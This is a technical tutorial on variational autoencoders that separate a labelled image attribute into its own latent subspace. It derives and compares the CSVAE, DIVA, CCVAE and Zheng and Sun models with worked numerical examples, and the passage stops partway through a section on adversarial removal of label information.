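# Separating a labelled attribute into its own latent subspace in variational autoencoders, and testing the separation by attribute transfer

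## Variational autoencoders, conditional models and what a clean split requires

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses a data point, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the other rebuilds the data point from that code. After training, changing the code and decoding it produces a changed image. However, ordinary training does not reserve particular numbers for particular attributes, so the numbers that describe a pair of glasses may be anywhere in the code and may also affect the nose and the lighting.

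Many image collections come with labels, for instance one bit per photograph for "wears glasses", and researchers have used these labels to try to split the code in two. An attribute subspace, with code w, should hold everything about the labelled attribute, including both whether there are glasses and whether the frames are thin, round or tinted. A residual subspace, with code z, should hold the rest of the picture. If the split is clean, one can take w from one photograph and z from another, decode the pair, and see the second person wearing the first person's glasses. Below, x stands for the image and y for its label. Where a model has no w, z stands for the whole code.

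### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assume that an image is generated in two steps. First, a code z is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then an image x is drawn from p(x|z), the distribution of images given the code, which a neural network called the decoder computes.

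Training aims to raise log p(x), the log probability of the real photographs under this assumption. Computing p(x) directly would require averaging p(x|z) over every possible code z, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore add a second network, the encoder, which takes an image and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. In the standard version, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code.

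The encoder's distribution is only an approximation to the true one, p(z|x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. Log p(x) equals a computable quantity plus the KL divergence between q(z|x) and p(z|x). Since that divergence cannot be negative, dropping it leaves a lower bound, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

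```
log p(x)  ≥  E[ log p(x|z) ]  −  KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
```

The average E runs over codes drawn from q(z|x). Training adjusts both networks to push the right-hand side up.

The first term is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder, given a code for x, assigns high probability to x itself. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance it amounts to minus the squared pixel error, up to constants. The second term compares the code distribution of this one image with the prior, and for Gaussians it has a closed form, summed over the coordinates of the code:

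```
KL  =  ½ Σ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )
```

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds about 0.82 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Storing a detail in the code therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term. Many later models multiply the KL term by a hand-chosen weight, which sets how much the reconstruction must improve to justify storing a detail.

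One practical obstacle remains. Training works by passing gradients backwards from the loss to the encoder, and a random draw in the middle blocks them. Kingma and Welling therefore write the draw as

```
z  =  μ + σ ⊙ ε
```

where ε is standard Gaussian noise from outside the network and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The value of z has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. In their experiments one draw per image was enough, with batches of 100 images.

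### Measuring what a code contains

To say that z does or does not "contain" the glasses, one needs a measure, and the literature on split codes uses two.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, write it for label y and code z as I(y;z) = H(y) − H(y|z), where H(y) is the entropy of the label (the uncertainty before seeing the code) and H(y|z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 50 of 100 portraits show glasses, H(y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If the first coordinate of z is positive for 40 of the 50 portraits with glasses and 10 of the 50 without, and the other coordinates have no bearing on glasses, the sign of the first coordinate predicts the label correctly 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then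 0.72 bits, so z holds 0.28 bits of information about the label, and such information in the residual code is called leakage.

Cross-entropy scores a predictor that outputs probabilities. It is the average, over all images, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. On the same 100 portraits, a predictor that uses the sign and answers with 80 per cent confidence is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Each right answer adds 0.32 bits and each wrong one 2.32 bits, so the average is 0.72 bits. A predictor that uses the same sign but answers with 99 per cent confidence is right just as often, but its average is 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by giving each label a probability of 50 per cent.

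The value 0.72 appears twice because H(y|z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor seeing only z can achieve, and the best possible predictor reaches it exactly. A classifier that predicts the label well from z therefore proves that z contains label information, but poor predictions may mean either that z is clean or that the classifier is weak. Cross-entropy alone, for example, would have indicated no leakage for the overconfident predictor above. Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which give cross-entropy in nats, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

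### Handing the label to the decoder

The simplest way to use a label is to make it an input of the decoder, next to z. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) does this in a model called M2. M2 treats an image x as generated from two independent variables, a class label y and a continuous code z with a standard Gaussian prior, and its decoder computes p(x|z,y). For handwritten digits, y specifies the digit, which leaves z to encode slant and other features of the handwriting.

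Their purpose was classification with few labels, so the objective has to cover labelled and unlabelled images. For an image with a known label the bound is the VAE's, with y added:

```
log p(x,y)  ≥  E[ log p(x|z,y) ]  +  log p(y)  −  KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z) )
```

For an unlabelled image, the model treats the label y as another unknown. A classifier q(y|x), part of the encoder, gives each possible label a probability. The objective evaluates the labelled bound once for every possible label, averages the results using those probabilities, and adds the entropy of q(y|x). The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes. Because the classifier appears only in the unlabelled part of the objective, it would learn nothing from the labelled images, so Kingma and colleagues add a cross-entropy classification loss on those images. With 100 labelled examples from MNIST, the standard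 collection of handwritten digits, M2 misclassified about 12 per cent of test digits. A version stacked on top of an ordinary VAE's code misclassified 3.3 per cent.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to editing. They encoded a test digit, kept its z, and decoded that z with each label in turn, which produced the other digits in the same handwriting. This is an attribute switch, a change of label value with no donor image. Judging by the published pictures, it worked on both MNIST and photographed house numbers.

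The name "conditional variational autoencoder" comes from Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, who had something else in mind. They wanted to predict a complicated output from an input when several outputs would fit, for example the missing three quarters of a digit from the visible quarter, or the outline of a bird from its photograph. Their condition is an image, and the thing the model encodes is the output. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Attribute2Image*, turned this around for faces and birds, with a list of attributes as the condition and the image as the output. In that arrangement the objective is

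```
log p(x|y)  ≥  E[ log p(x|z,y) ]  −  KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z) )
```

which is the labelled bound of Kingma and colleagues without the term log p(y). The derivation is the one for the plain VAE with y as a given throughout.

In the original paper, Sohn and colleagues let the prior depend on the condition, written p(z|y) in the present notation, and remark that one can drop the dependence. This choice hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a good deal for a split code, because under p(z|y) the model may put the codes of people with glasses in one region and everyone else's in another without increasing the KL term. Under a single prior p(z), such a separation increases the KL term at least somewhat.

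### Why the decoder can ignore the label

Someone might train a conditional VAE on faces with y = 1 for glasses, encode an image of a person wearing them, set y to 0 and decode. The decoder may well fail to remove the glasses.

1. The label is a single bit. It cannot say whether the frames are thick, round or tinted, yet the decoder needs to know in order to rebuild the pixels around the eyes. The only other input is z, so the style of the glasses goes into z.
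2. A description of the frames normally gives away that there are frames. Along with the style, z now carries the label.
3. Given such a z, the label is worth nothing to the decoder. The most that reading y can add to the average reconstruction term is I(x;y|z), the information that label and image share for someone who already knows z, and this can never exceed H(y|z). If z determines the label, H(y|z) is zero. The gradients that would teach the decoder to respond to y fade away with the benefit.
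4. Nothing in training exposes the problem. Every image arrives with its own correct label, so z and y always agree. The combination "z of a wearer, y = 0" first occurs when somebody tries an edit, and what the decoder does with it is an accident of training.

Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020) emphasize the first and third of these steps in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*. They argue that the information associated with a label is richer than the label itself, and that if the label is the only variable set aside for the attribute, the extra information gets mixed into the rest of the code. The continuous code also has far more capacity than a categorical label, so it is hard to ensure that the model uses the label at all.

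The KL term does push the other way, and one can work out how hard. Averaged over the dataset it equals I(x,y;z), the information that z holds about image and label together, plus a term for the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. The first part splits further:

```
I(x,y;z)  =  I(y;z)  +  I(x;z|y)
```

Storing the label in z therefore adds I(y;z) to the KL term, which for a one-bit label is at most 0.69 nats per image. A perfect optimiser with networks of unlimited capacity would avoid this penalty by keeping the label out of z and reading y instead. In real training, the penalty has little influence because it is small compared with the reconstruction term, which includes all 12,288 values of a 64 × 64 colour image. Lowering the KL weight to get sharper pictures shrinks the penalty in the same proportion.

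An autoencoder with no KL term lacks even this small pressure. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) uses such an autoencoder and reports that, without extra constraints, the decoder ignores the attributes and changing y at test time has no effect. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that nothing in the conditional VAE forces z to discard the label, and that encoding label-specific information in z improves reconstruction. But a bare second copy of y in z adds nothing for a decoder that already receives y. The style information in z improves the reconstruction, and the label comes along with it.

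How often the failure occurs in practice is less clear than the argument suggests. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, found that a conditional model produced an unsmiling face in only 22 per cent of attempts. The plain conditional VAE that Klys and colleagues trained as a baseline switched glasses successfully in 96 per cent, according to a classifier. The two experiments differ in attribute, architecture and loss weights, and neither paper isolates the cause. A low KL weight is the obvious explanation for the first result, but a different network that Creswell and colleagues trained with a weight forty times higher also failed.

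The size of the label seems to affect whether the decoder uses it. Creswell and colleagues expect problems when the label vector is small next to the other inputs. The conditional models of Yan and colleagues used larger labels, with 73 attributes for faces and 312 for birds, against a latent code of 256 numbers. Lample and colleagues feed the label into every layer of the decoder, which gives it more chances to affect the output. With either approach, if an attribute has only one bit to itself, its style still has to be encoded in z. Even a decoder that uses the label perfectly can then only switch glasses on or off, not transfer a particular pair from one face to another.

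This is a reason to use a separate code w that can also represent style. The conditional subspace VAE (CSVAE) of Klys and colleagues and the characteristic-capturing VAE (CCVAE) of Joy and colleagues both introduce such a code.

### Three requirements of a clean split

Adding w provides a separate subspace for the label, but it does not guarantee that w will hold the right information. Slavutsky and colleagues state the target as a set of assumptions about how images arise: the label influences w, the code z is independent of the label, and the image depends on the label only through w. They also insist that z remain informative. For editing, this amounts to three requirements.

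- **w suffices for the attribute.** One can predict y from w alone, and the decoder can draw the attribute, style included, from what w tells it.
- **z says nothing about the label.** In symbols, I(y;z) = 0.
- **The decoder uses both codes.** Changing w with z held fixed changes the attribute, and changing z with w held fixed changes the rest.

A model can easily satisfy some of these requirements and miss the others. Suppose Ana wears thick round glasses, Ben wears thin wire ones, and Carl wears none and has bushy eyebrows.

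Suppose first that the encoder writes each person's glasses fully into w but also leaves a trace of them in z, and that the decoder uses both. Then w suffices and both codes are in use, but z is not clean. Combining Ben's z with Ana's w gives thick round frames over a faint outline of Ben's wire ones. Combining Ben's z with Carl's w should give a bare face, but the outline remains. In a worse variant, the decoder takes the glasses only from z. A classifier trained on w would still predict the label without error, but exchanging w would not change the picture. The first requirement therefore includes both predicting the attribute from w and rendering it from w.

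Suppose that w holds only the presence of glasses, and that one coordinate of z encodes the thickness of the frames for people with glasses and the thickness of the eyebrows for people without. If that coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, and the rest of z adds no information about the label, then I(y;z) is zero and no classifier can read the label from z. The decoder also uses both codes, because w determines which thickness the coordinate sets. But w does not hold the thickness of the frames, so if we combine Carl's z with Ana's w, Carl gets glasses whose thickness comes from his own eyebrows. This switches the attribute but does not transfer it, since a transfer should make the donor's version of the attribute appear in the recipient. A test for the label in z would not detect this failure.

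In the final case, z is the same constant for every image, and w encodes the entire face. This z is independent of the label, and w is enough to determine whether the person wears glasses, but decoding Ben's z with Ana's w returns a picture of Ana. Independence alone is easy to achieve because a code that contains no information satisfies it.

The requirements support one another to some extent. Lample and colleagues point out that once the latent code is invariant to the attribute, the decoder has to use the attribute input to rebuild the original. If z holds no trace of glasses, a decoder that ignores w can do no better than a compromise between faces with and without them. Slavutsky and colleagues show this with a second decoder that receives only z, which draws the same intermediate "pseudo-glasses" on every face. Conversely, a model with a small w has to use z to reconstruct well. Klys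 and colleagues, for example, give each attribute only two numbers, which are too few to describe a whole face. Good reconstruction, a clean z and a small w therefore largely secure the third requirement, but they do not rule out the double-duty coordinate, where a correct label masks the attribute's style remaining in z.

### Two face datasets

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 labelled attributes. For glasses, Klys et al. and Slavutsky et al. both keep every image with glasses and twice as many without (35,712 images in total for Slavutsky et al.). A classifier that always predicts "no glasses" is therefore right two thirds of the time.

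The Toronto Faces Dataset contains about 120,000 greyscale face images, only some of which are labelled with the person's identity and one of seven expressions, such as anger, surprise or neutral. Klys and colleagues trained a network to classify expressions using the roughly 4,000 labelled images, applied it to the others and kept the images for which it gave one expression a probability of at least 0.9. Most of the labels in their final set of about 60,000 images are therefore the network's predictions.

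## Giving each labelled attribute its own subspace

One label bit cannot encode a style, so a conditional VAE encodes the shape of Ana's frames in z. Joy and colleagues point out that z then holds the details of every labelled attribute. For a face with 18 labels, z encodes the curve of the smile, the thickness of the frames and the wave of the hair along with the pose and the background, and nothing marks which numbers in z belong to which attribute.

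This limits editing in two ways. A user cannot make a smile slightly broader, because the only available operation is flipping the bit. Adding a smile to a serious face also gives only one result, although there are many ways to smile. Getting a different smile requires changing z, which changes other things as well.

Joy and colleagues then consider three uses of labels. Classification requires a way to predict the label from the code, generating a face with a given label requires a way to draw codes that fit the label, and editing requires knowing which part of the code to change. None of these requires the label itself to be part of the code. The label can stay outside the code and influence a group of continuous numbers, w, which can then represent the style as well.

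Four models published between 2018 and 2020 follow this plan. In all of them, the decoder receives w and z but not the label. They differ in how the label influences w and in whether anything removes information about the label from z.

### The conditional subspace VAE

The CSVAE of Klys and colleagues assumes that an image arises in four steps. Nature picks a label y, then a code w from a distribution that depends on y, then a code z from a distribution that does not, and finally an image that depends on w and z. The joint distribution is

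```
p(x,y,w,z)  =  p(y) · p(w|y) · p(z) · p(x|w,z)
```

The model assumes that the residual code z is independent of both w and y, and that the label y gives no further information about the image once w and z are known. With k attributes, y is a list of k bits and w consists of k blocks, w₁ to w_k, each with its own prior p(w_i|y_i).

Training needs a lower bound on log p(x,y). The probability p(x,y) is the joint distribution summed over all possible codes, and one can rewrite that sum as an average over codes drawn from an encoder q(w,z|x,y):

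```
log p(x,y)  =  log E[ p(x,y,w,z) / q(w,z|x,y) ]
            ≥  E[ log p(x,y,w,z) − log q(w,z|x,y) ]
```

The second line uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Klys and colleagues then split the encoder into two separate networks. One computes q(z|x) from the image alone, and the other computes q(w|x,y) from the image and the label. Putting the joint distribution into the bound and sorting the terms gives

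```
log p(x,y)  ≥  E[ log p(x|w,z) ]
               −  KL( q(w|x,y) ‖ p(w|y) )
               −  KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
               +  log p(y)
```

The last term does not depend on the networks, so it does not affect training. The remaining terms form the ordinary VAE bound, but with two KL terms instead of one.

The label-dependent prior p(w|y) encourages the model to store the label in w rather than z. As in a conditional VAE, the average KL term for z includes I(y;z), which is at most 0.69 nats for each bit of the label. The KL term for w compares each code with the prior for its own label. Its average is I(x;w|y), the information that w holds about the image beyond the label, plus the mismatch between each class's codes and its prior. This average doesn't include I(y;w), so w can store the label without increasing the KL term.

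The KL penalties, however, favour storing the style of the frames in z rather than w. A nat of detail about the frames adds a nat to the KL term of whichever code stores it, and Klys and colleagues give the KL term of w a weight of 1 and that of z a weight of 0.2. The penalty for the same detail is therefore five times as large in w as in z, though both penalties are small next to the reconstruction term, which has a weight of 20. Klys and colleagues also note that the bound assumes an independent z without enforcing it, and they add an adversary, a network that learns to predict the label from z while the encoder of z learns to make it fail.

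### What a misplaced code costs

Klys and colleagues do not learn the priors on w. They give every attribute a block of two numbers, so that one can plot it, and print these distributions:

```
p(w_i | y_i = 1)  =  N( mean (0, 0),  σ (0.1, 0.1) )
p(w_i | y_i = 0)  =  N( mean (3, 3),  σ (1, 1) )
```

The KL divergence from an encoder's Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to a prior with mean m and standard deviation s is, for each coordinate,

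```
KL  =  log(s/σ)  +  ( σ² + (μ − m)² ) / (2s²)  −  ½
```

If the encoder places the code for an image with y_i = 1 in the other class's region, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the logarithm is log 0.1 = −2.3 and the fraction is (1 + 9)/0.02 = 500. The total is 497.2 nats per coordinate, or about 994 for the block. In the opposite mistake, an image with y_i = 0 has a code with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The logarithm is then +2.3, the fraction is 9.01/2 = 4.5, and the total for the block is about 12.6 nats.

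The two mistakes cover the same distance, but the KL term measures distance in units of the prior's width. In each coordinate, the point (3, 3) lies 30 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow prior, while the origin lies 3 from the centre of the wide one. (If σ in the printed formula meant the variance, the penalties would be about 97 and 10.4 nats, with the same asymmetry.) Even the smaller penalty is far larger than the 0.69 nats that weakly discourage a label bit in z. A code that equals the prior of its own class has no penalty, but it carries only the label and no style.

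A wide Gaussian also makes distinct styles easier for the decoder to learn. Since only relative distances count in the KL term, a narrow Gaussian can in principle hold as many styles with the same KL penalty, but the decoder would have to draw quite different glasses frames from codes a tenth of a unit apart. A smooth network learns this less easily than it learns to respond to a difference of one unit. The wide Gaussian is therefore better suited to the class that has styles to represent, which is the people with glasses.

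The printed formula instead puts images with y_i = 1 in the narrow cloud at the origin, which contradicts the next lines, where Klys and colleagues state that images with the attribute end up away from the origin. Their editing procedure fits the text. To give a face attribute j, it sets the blocks of all other attributes to zero and tries points on a grid around (3, 3) in block j. Under the formula as printed, those zeros would switch all the other attributes on. Anyone who rebuilds the model for editing should probably put y_i = 0 at the origin. The penalty of 994 nats then applies to a face without glasses whose code is in the glasses region, and the penalty of 12.6 nats to a face with glasses whose code is in the no-glasses region.

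One of their experiments, on the swiss roll, does follow the formula. The swiss roll is a standard test set for dimensionality reduction, made up of points on a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space. Klys and colleagues generated 10,000 points, cut the roll in half, labelled the halves 0 and 1, and trained a CSVAE with two-dimensional z and w. The two halves overlap in a plot of z but lie apart in a plot of w, where the points labelled 1 are near the origin. A plot of one coordinate of z against one of w shows the whole roll in its familiar form, so the model needs both codes to describe a point.

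This illustrates well what the model should do in an easy case, with clean labels and four latent dimensions for three-dimensional data. The overlap in z suggests that little label information remains there, though a classifier might still find some that isn't visible. The separation in w is weaker evidence than it looks, because the encoder of w receives the label as input.

### An encoder that needs the label

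In a CSVAE, predicting y from w does not test whether w encodes anything from the image. An encoder that ignored the image and copied y would produce two perfectly separated clusters in w, even if the labels were assigned at random. With each cluster matching its prior, the KL term would be zero. To find out whether w also holds the style, one has to look at decoded images.

In the pictures that Klys and colleagues publish, moving through the glasses block with z fixed gave one face various rims and several kinds of sunglasses, and moving through the facial hair block gave moustaches and beards of varying thickness. Some expressions in the Toronto faces varied along both coordinates of their block and others varied much less, which Klys and colleagues explain by the content of the dataset. A grid becomes impractical for blocks with more than two dimensions, so they suggest moving along the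 principal components instead, which are the directions in which the codes of images with the attribute vary most.

Switching an attribute on a photograph requires no label, because one encodes z from the image alone and picks w by hand. To transfer Ana's glasses to Ben, however, one needs Ana's w, and computing it requires her label. If her photograph is unlabelled, a person or a separate classifier has to supply the label first. If that label is wrong, the code will most likely land in the wrong cloud, since training penalised every disagreement between the code and the given label. Klys and colleagues left training with partly missing labels to future work.

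### DIVA: classifiers that read only w

The alternative is to let the encoder of w see only the image, and to use the label during training to check what w contains. Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues (2019), in *DIVA*, do this for a different purpose. Their problem is domain generalisation: training a classifier on images from several sources, such as patients or hospitals, so that it also works on a source absent from the training data. They divide the code into three parts. In the present notation, w belongs to the class label y, a second attribute code w_d belongs to the source label d, and z is the residual. Training maximises

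```
E[ log p(x|w,w_d,z) ]
  −  β KL( q(w|x) ‖ p(w|y) )
  −  β KL( q(w_d|x) ‖ p(w_d|d) )
  −  β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
  +  α E[ log q(y|w) ]  +  α_d E[ log q(d|w_d) ]
```

The last line contains two classifiers, one predicting y from w alone and the other predicting d from w_d alone. The encoders are trained to make both accurate. Each code has its own encoder network because sharing parameters between the encoders reduced accuracy on unseen sources.

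The priors p(w|y) and p(w_d|d) are small networks that turn a label into a mean and a standard deviation, and they train with the rest of the model. Unlike the fixed priors of the CSVAE, the Gaussians for different labels could drift together until they coincide, and the KL term would then not penalise a w that carries no label information. The classifiers prevent this because they can predict the labels only if the codes differ between them. Ilse and colleagues weight the classifiers heavily, with α = 3,500 and α_d = 2,000 for digits, and 75,000 and 100,000 for photographs of blood cells, while β rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100 passes through the data. They regard the whole variational bound as a regulariser for the classifier of y, whereas someone who wants to edit images would put the generative model first and use the classifier to support it.

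With such weights, w will almost certainly contain the label. However, only the single prior p(z) acts on z, and Slavutsky and colleagues criticise DIVA for having no stronger term against leakage. Some leakage appears in the experiments of Ilse and colleagues, who trained a version of DIVA with two numbers per code on 5,000 digit images at five rotation angles. The codes w formed ten clusters, one per digit, and the codes w_d formed five, one per angle. The residual code z followed line thickness and digit width. Width is reasonable for a residual code to hold, but it reveals part of the label: the 1s, which are narrow, gathered in one corner of z. One coordinate of z also varied with the rotation angle.

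Ilse and colleagues also studied a case closer to real use, with 5,922 images of red blood cells from ten patients. The patient was d and the presence of a malaria parasite was y. When they decoded one code at a time, w_d produced the colour of the cell, z its shape and w the location of the parasite. They then trained probes on the codes from nine patients and tested them on the tenth, holding out each patient in turn. Probes on w predicted the parasite label with 88 to 97 per cent accuracy, always better than guessing the more common label every time. Probes on z never did better than that guess.

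This is weaker evidence for a clean z than it may seem. The more common label made up 81 to 90 per cent of each patient's cells, and a probe can pick up real information about parasites without being more accurate than always guessing that label. For one patient, the probe on z was only 56 per cent accurate, when always guessing the more common label would have scored 90. If z held no label information, the probe would have given the common label nearly every time, so it must have learned some pattern from the other nine patients that did not hold for this one.

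The partition itself seems to help. On digits at an unseen rotation angle, DIVA averaged 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.9 for an ordinary VAE with one undivided code and the same two classifiers. To switch an attribute, Ilse and colleagues replace w with a draw from p(w|y) for the new label. In their pictures, the digit changes while the angle and line thickness stay the same. Repeated draws would give different versions of the new digit.

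### CCVAE: one block and one classifier per label

Joy and colleagues arrive at a similar model from the editing side. They first consider a plain VAE with a classifier attached to w. It pulls label information into w, but with many labels the smile and the glasses would be mixed together inside w much as they were inside z. The CCVAE therefore divides w into blocks, and both the classifier and the learned prior respect the division:

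```
q(y|w)  =  q(y₁|w₁) · q(y₂|w₂) · … · q(y_k|w_k)
p(w|y)  =  p(w₁|y₁) · p(w₂|y₂) · … · p(w_k|y_k)
```

The classifier for "smiling" takes only the smiling block as input, so that block must contain the information the classifier needs. The CelebA model uses 18 labels, with 18 numbers for w and 27 for z, so each attribute gets one number. A single number can represent anything from a faint smile to a broad one, but it cannot vary the width of the smile and the visibility of the teeth independently.

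The encoder q(w,z|x) sees only the image, yet a bound on log p(x,y) calls for a distribution over codes given both image and label. Joy and colleagues obtain it from Bayes' rule:

```
q(w,z|x,y)  =  q(y|w) · q(w,z|x) / q(y|x)
```

Here q(y|x) is the classifier's output averaged over all codes w that the encoder considers possible for the image. Putting this into the usual bound gives

```
log p(x,y)  ≥  E[ r · log( p(x|w,z) p(w|y) p(z) / ( q(y|w) q(w,z|x) ) ) ]
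               +  log q(y|x)  +  log p(y)

r  =  q(y|w) / q(y|x)
```

The bound averages over codes that the encoder draws without access to the label, and the weight r corrects for this. Suppose an image shows Ana, who is labelled as wearing glasses, and the encoder draws two codes. The classifier gives glasses a probability of 0.9 from the first code and 0.3 from the second. Dividing each probability by their average, 0.6, gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so the code that fits Ana's label better counts three times as much in the bound. The label therefore affects how much the decoder learns from each code, although no encoder receives it.

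The term log q(y|x) is a classification loss. Kingma and colleagues had to add one to M2 by hand, but here it follows from the derivation because the unobserved w always lies between image and label. Joy and colleagues found that increasing its weight had little effect on accuracy, so there is one fewer number to tune than in DIVA. The classifier's gradients were very noisy, so Joy and colleagues reduced the noise by blocking the gradient that would pass through the sampled w into q(y|w) inside the average.

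For an image without a label, the exact bound would sum over all combinations of labels, and 18 bits have 262,144 of them. Joy and colleagues avoid the sum by drawing labels from the classifier and applying Jensen's inequality a second time, which gives a looser bound:

```
log p(x)  ≥  E[ log( p(x|w,z) p(w|y) p(z) p(y) / ( q(y|w) q(w,z|x) ) ) ]
```

With labels for 0.4 per cent of the CelebA images, the CCVAE predicted attributes with 83.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.4 per cent for M2. With labels for all the images, the accuracies were 90.0 and 89.3 per cent. The continuous w at least does not make classification less accurate.

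Joy and colleagues also state that the partition forces the information for each label into its own block "only", but the objective does not enforce this exclusivity. The classifier for smiling ensures that the smiling block contains the label, but no term forbids a second copy in z or in the block for another attribute. The KL term discourages a copy in z only weakly, as it does in a conditional VAE. The classifier also requires only the label to be in w, so whether the style is encoded there or in z depends on which helps reconstruction.

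Their pictures suggest that some style does move into w. When they sampled several values for one block and kept the rest of the code fixed, the pixels that varied were mostly in the expected area, such as around the neck for "wearing necktie". The necktie block also encoded whether the person wears a shirt or has a bare neck, and the smiling block changed the jaw line as well as the mouth. A block encodes whatever tends to occur with its label, as far as a single number can represent it.

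To compare DIVA directly with the CCVAE, Joy and colleagues adapted it to attributes by dropping w_d and giving each label its own block. The adapted version has almost the same structure as the CCVAE but needs a classifier weight set by hand. Joy and colleagues blame its poorer reconstructions on how large that weight is.

### Zheng and Sun: the prior as classifier

In DIVA and the CCVAE, a learned prior describes where the codes of each class lie, and a separate classifier checks that the classes can be told apart. Zheng and Sun (2018), in *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions*, use one set of Gaussians for both purposes, with a learned mean μ_y and a learned diagonal covariance Σ_y for each class. Separate encoders map the image to w and z, and neither receives the label.

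The encoder of w outputs a single point ŵ without any noise. Two losses act on it:

```
L_cls  =  − log [ N(ŵ; μ_y, Σ_y) / Σ_k N(ŵ; μ_k, Σ_k) ]
L_lkd  =  − log N(ŵ; μ_y, Σ_y)
```

The fraction in L_cls is the probability that ŵ came from the Gaussian of its own class, if all classes are equally common. Minimising L_cls therefore pushes the classes apart. L_lkd, which has a weight of 0.1, pulls each code towards the centre of its class. Zheng and Sun show that minimising L_cls corresponds to raising a lower bound on the mutual information between w and the label, and that L_lkd is what remains of the KL term when the encoder's variance shrinks to zero.

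That last step drops a term that does not depend on ŵ, so the gradients are unaffected. But the term is infinite, so the result is no longer a usable bound on log p(x). In an ordinary VAE, a more precise code increases the KL term. In this model, the decoder receives w at full precision with no penalty for this precision, and only the pull towards the class centre restrains w. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, w has 100 numbers and z has 200, and 100 numbers without noise can encode much more than the class.

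Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the encoder of w and the class Gaussians take three steps on the two losses above. In the second, both encoders and the decoder take one joint step that includes reconstruction. The class covariances tend to keep shrinking, which makes training unstable, so Zheng and Sun cut the covariances' learning rate sharply after two passes through the data. During the joint step, an adversary acts on z, as in the CSVAE, and a second adversarial network, which classifies images as real or generated, makes the decoder's output sharper.

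Their main label is a person's identity, with 530 people in the training set. Moving w within one person's Gaussian while z was fixed could add a beard or wrinkles, or remove make-up. Moving z while w was fixed changed pose, expression and lighting in much the same way for everyone. Because the label is identity, expression counts as style and belongs in z, whereas it would belong in w if the label were "smiling". The encoders also handled people outside the labelled set. After further training on unlabelled photographs of 200 others, the model combined one new person's w with another's z, and the identity follows w in the published pictures.

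The table compares the four models as their original papers define them. Slavutsky and colleagues define two of them differently. Their CSVAE decoder takes w and y instead of the original w and z, and their CCVAE prior on z depends on the label, whereas the original prior is a standard Gaussian.

| Model | Who sees the label | What shapes w | What guards z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE, Klys and colleagues | The encoder of w, in training and in use; the prior on w and the adversary, in training | A fixed Gaussian for each label value, with two numbers per attribute | A standard Gaussian prior and an adversary |
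| DIVA, Ilse and colleagues | The priors and the classifiers, in training only | A learned Gaussian for each label value and a heavily weighted classifier | A standard Gaussian prior |
| CCVAE, Joy and colleagues | The prior on w and the classifiers, in training only | A learned Gaussian for each label value and one classifier per block, with one number per attribute on CelebA | A standard Gaussian prior |
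| Two-encoder model, Zheng and Sun | The class Gaussians, the adversary and the network that judges images, in training only | A learned Gaussian for each class, which also serves as the classifier; w is a point without noise | A standard Gaussian prior and an adversary |

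## Removing the label from the residual subspace with an adversary

Because the KL term only weakly discourages label information in z, Klys and colleagues and Zheng and Sun add an adversary that tries to predict y from z, as two groups had done before them for models without a separate w. Write r(y|z) for the probability that the adversary gives to label y when its input is z. In the basic version, the adversary's weights ψ and the encoder's weights φ move the same quantity in opposite directions:

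```
min over ψ,  max over φ :   E[ − log r(y|z) ]
```

Training is a min-max game between the encoder and the adversary. If z contained no information about the label, even the best adversary could only output each label's overall frequency. Published versions differ in what the encoder maximises, which affects how much information about the label remains in z.

### One step of adversarial information factorization

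Creswell and colleagues gave their version this name. Their encoder outputs the residual code z and a single number, its estimate of the label, which is used in place of w. A training step runs as follows.

1. The encoder maps a batch of images to codes and label estimates, and the decoder rebuilds the images from both.
2. The adversary, which they call the auxiliary network, receives z and nothing else. It outputs r(y|z).
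3. The cross-entropy between this output and the true label is the auxiliary loss, L_aux.
4. Each network takes one gradient step. The auxiliary network lowers L_aux, while the encoder lowers L_enc − L_aux.

L_enc contains the reconstruction error, the KL term, a classification loss for the label estimate, and a term from another network that scores whether images look real. The minus sign in front of L_aux makes the encoder increase the loss that the auxiliary network reduces. Suppose the auxiliary network assigns a probability of 0.8 to Ana's glasses, which gives a loss of 0.22 nats. The auxiliary network's update changes its weights to raise this probability. The encoder's update passes a gradient back through the auxiliary network, leaving its weights unchanged, and shifts Ana's z to lower the probability. If the probability fell to 0.6, the loss would rise to 0.51 nats.

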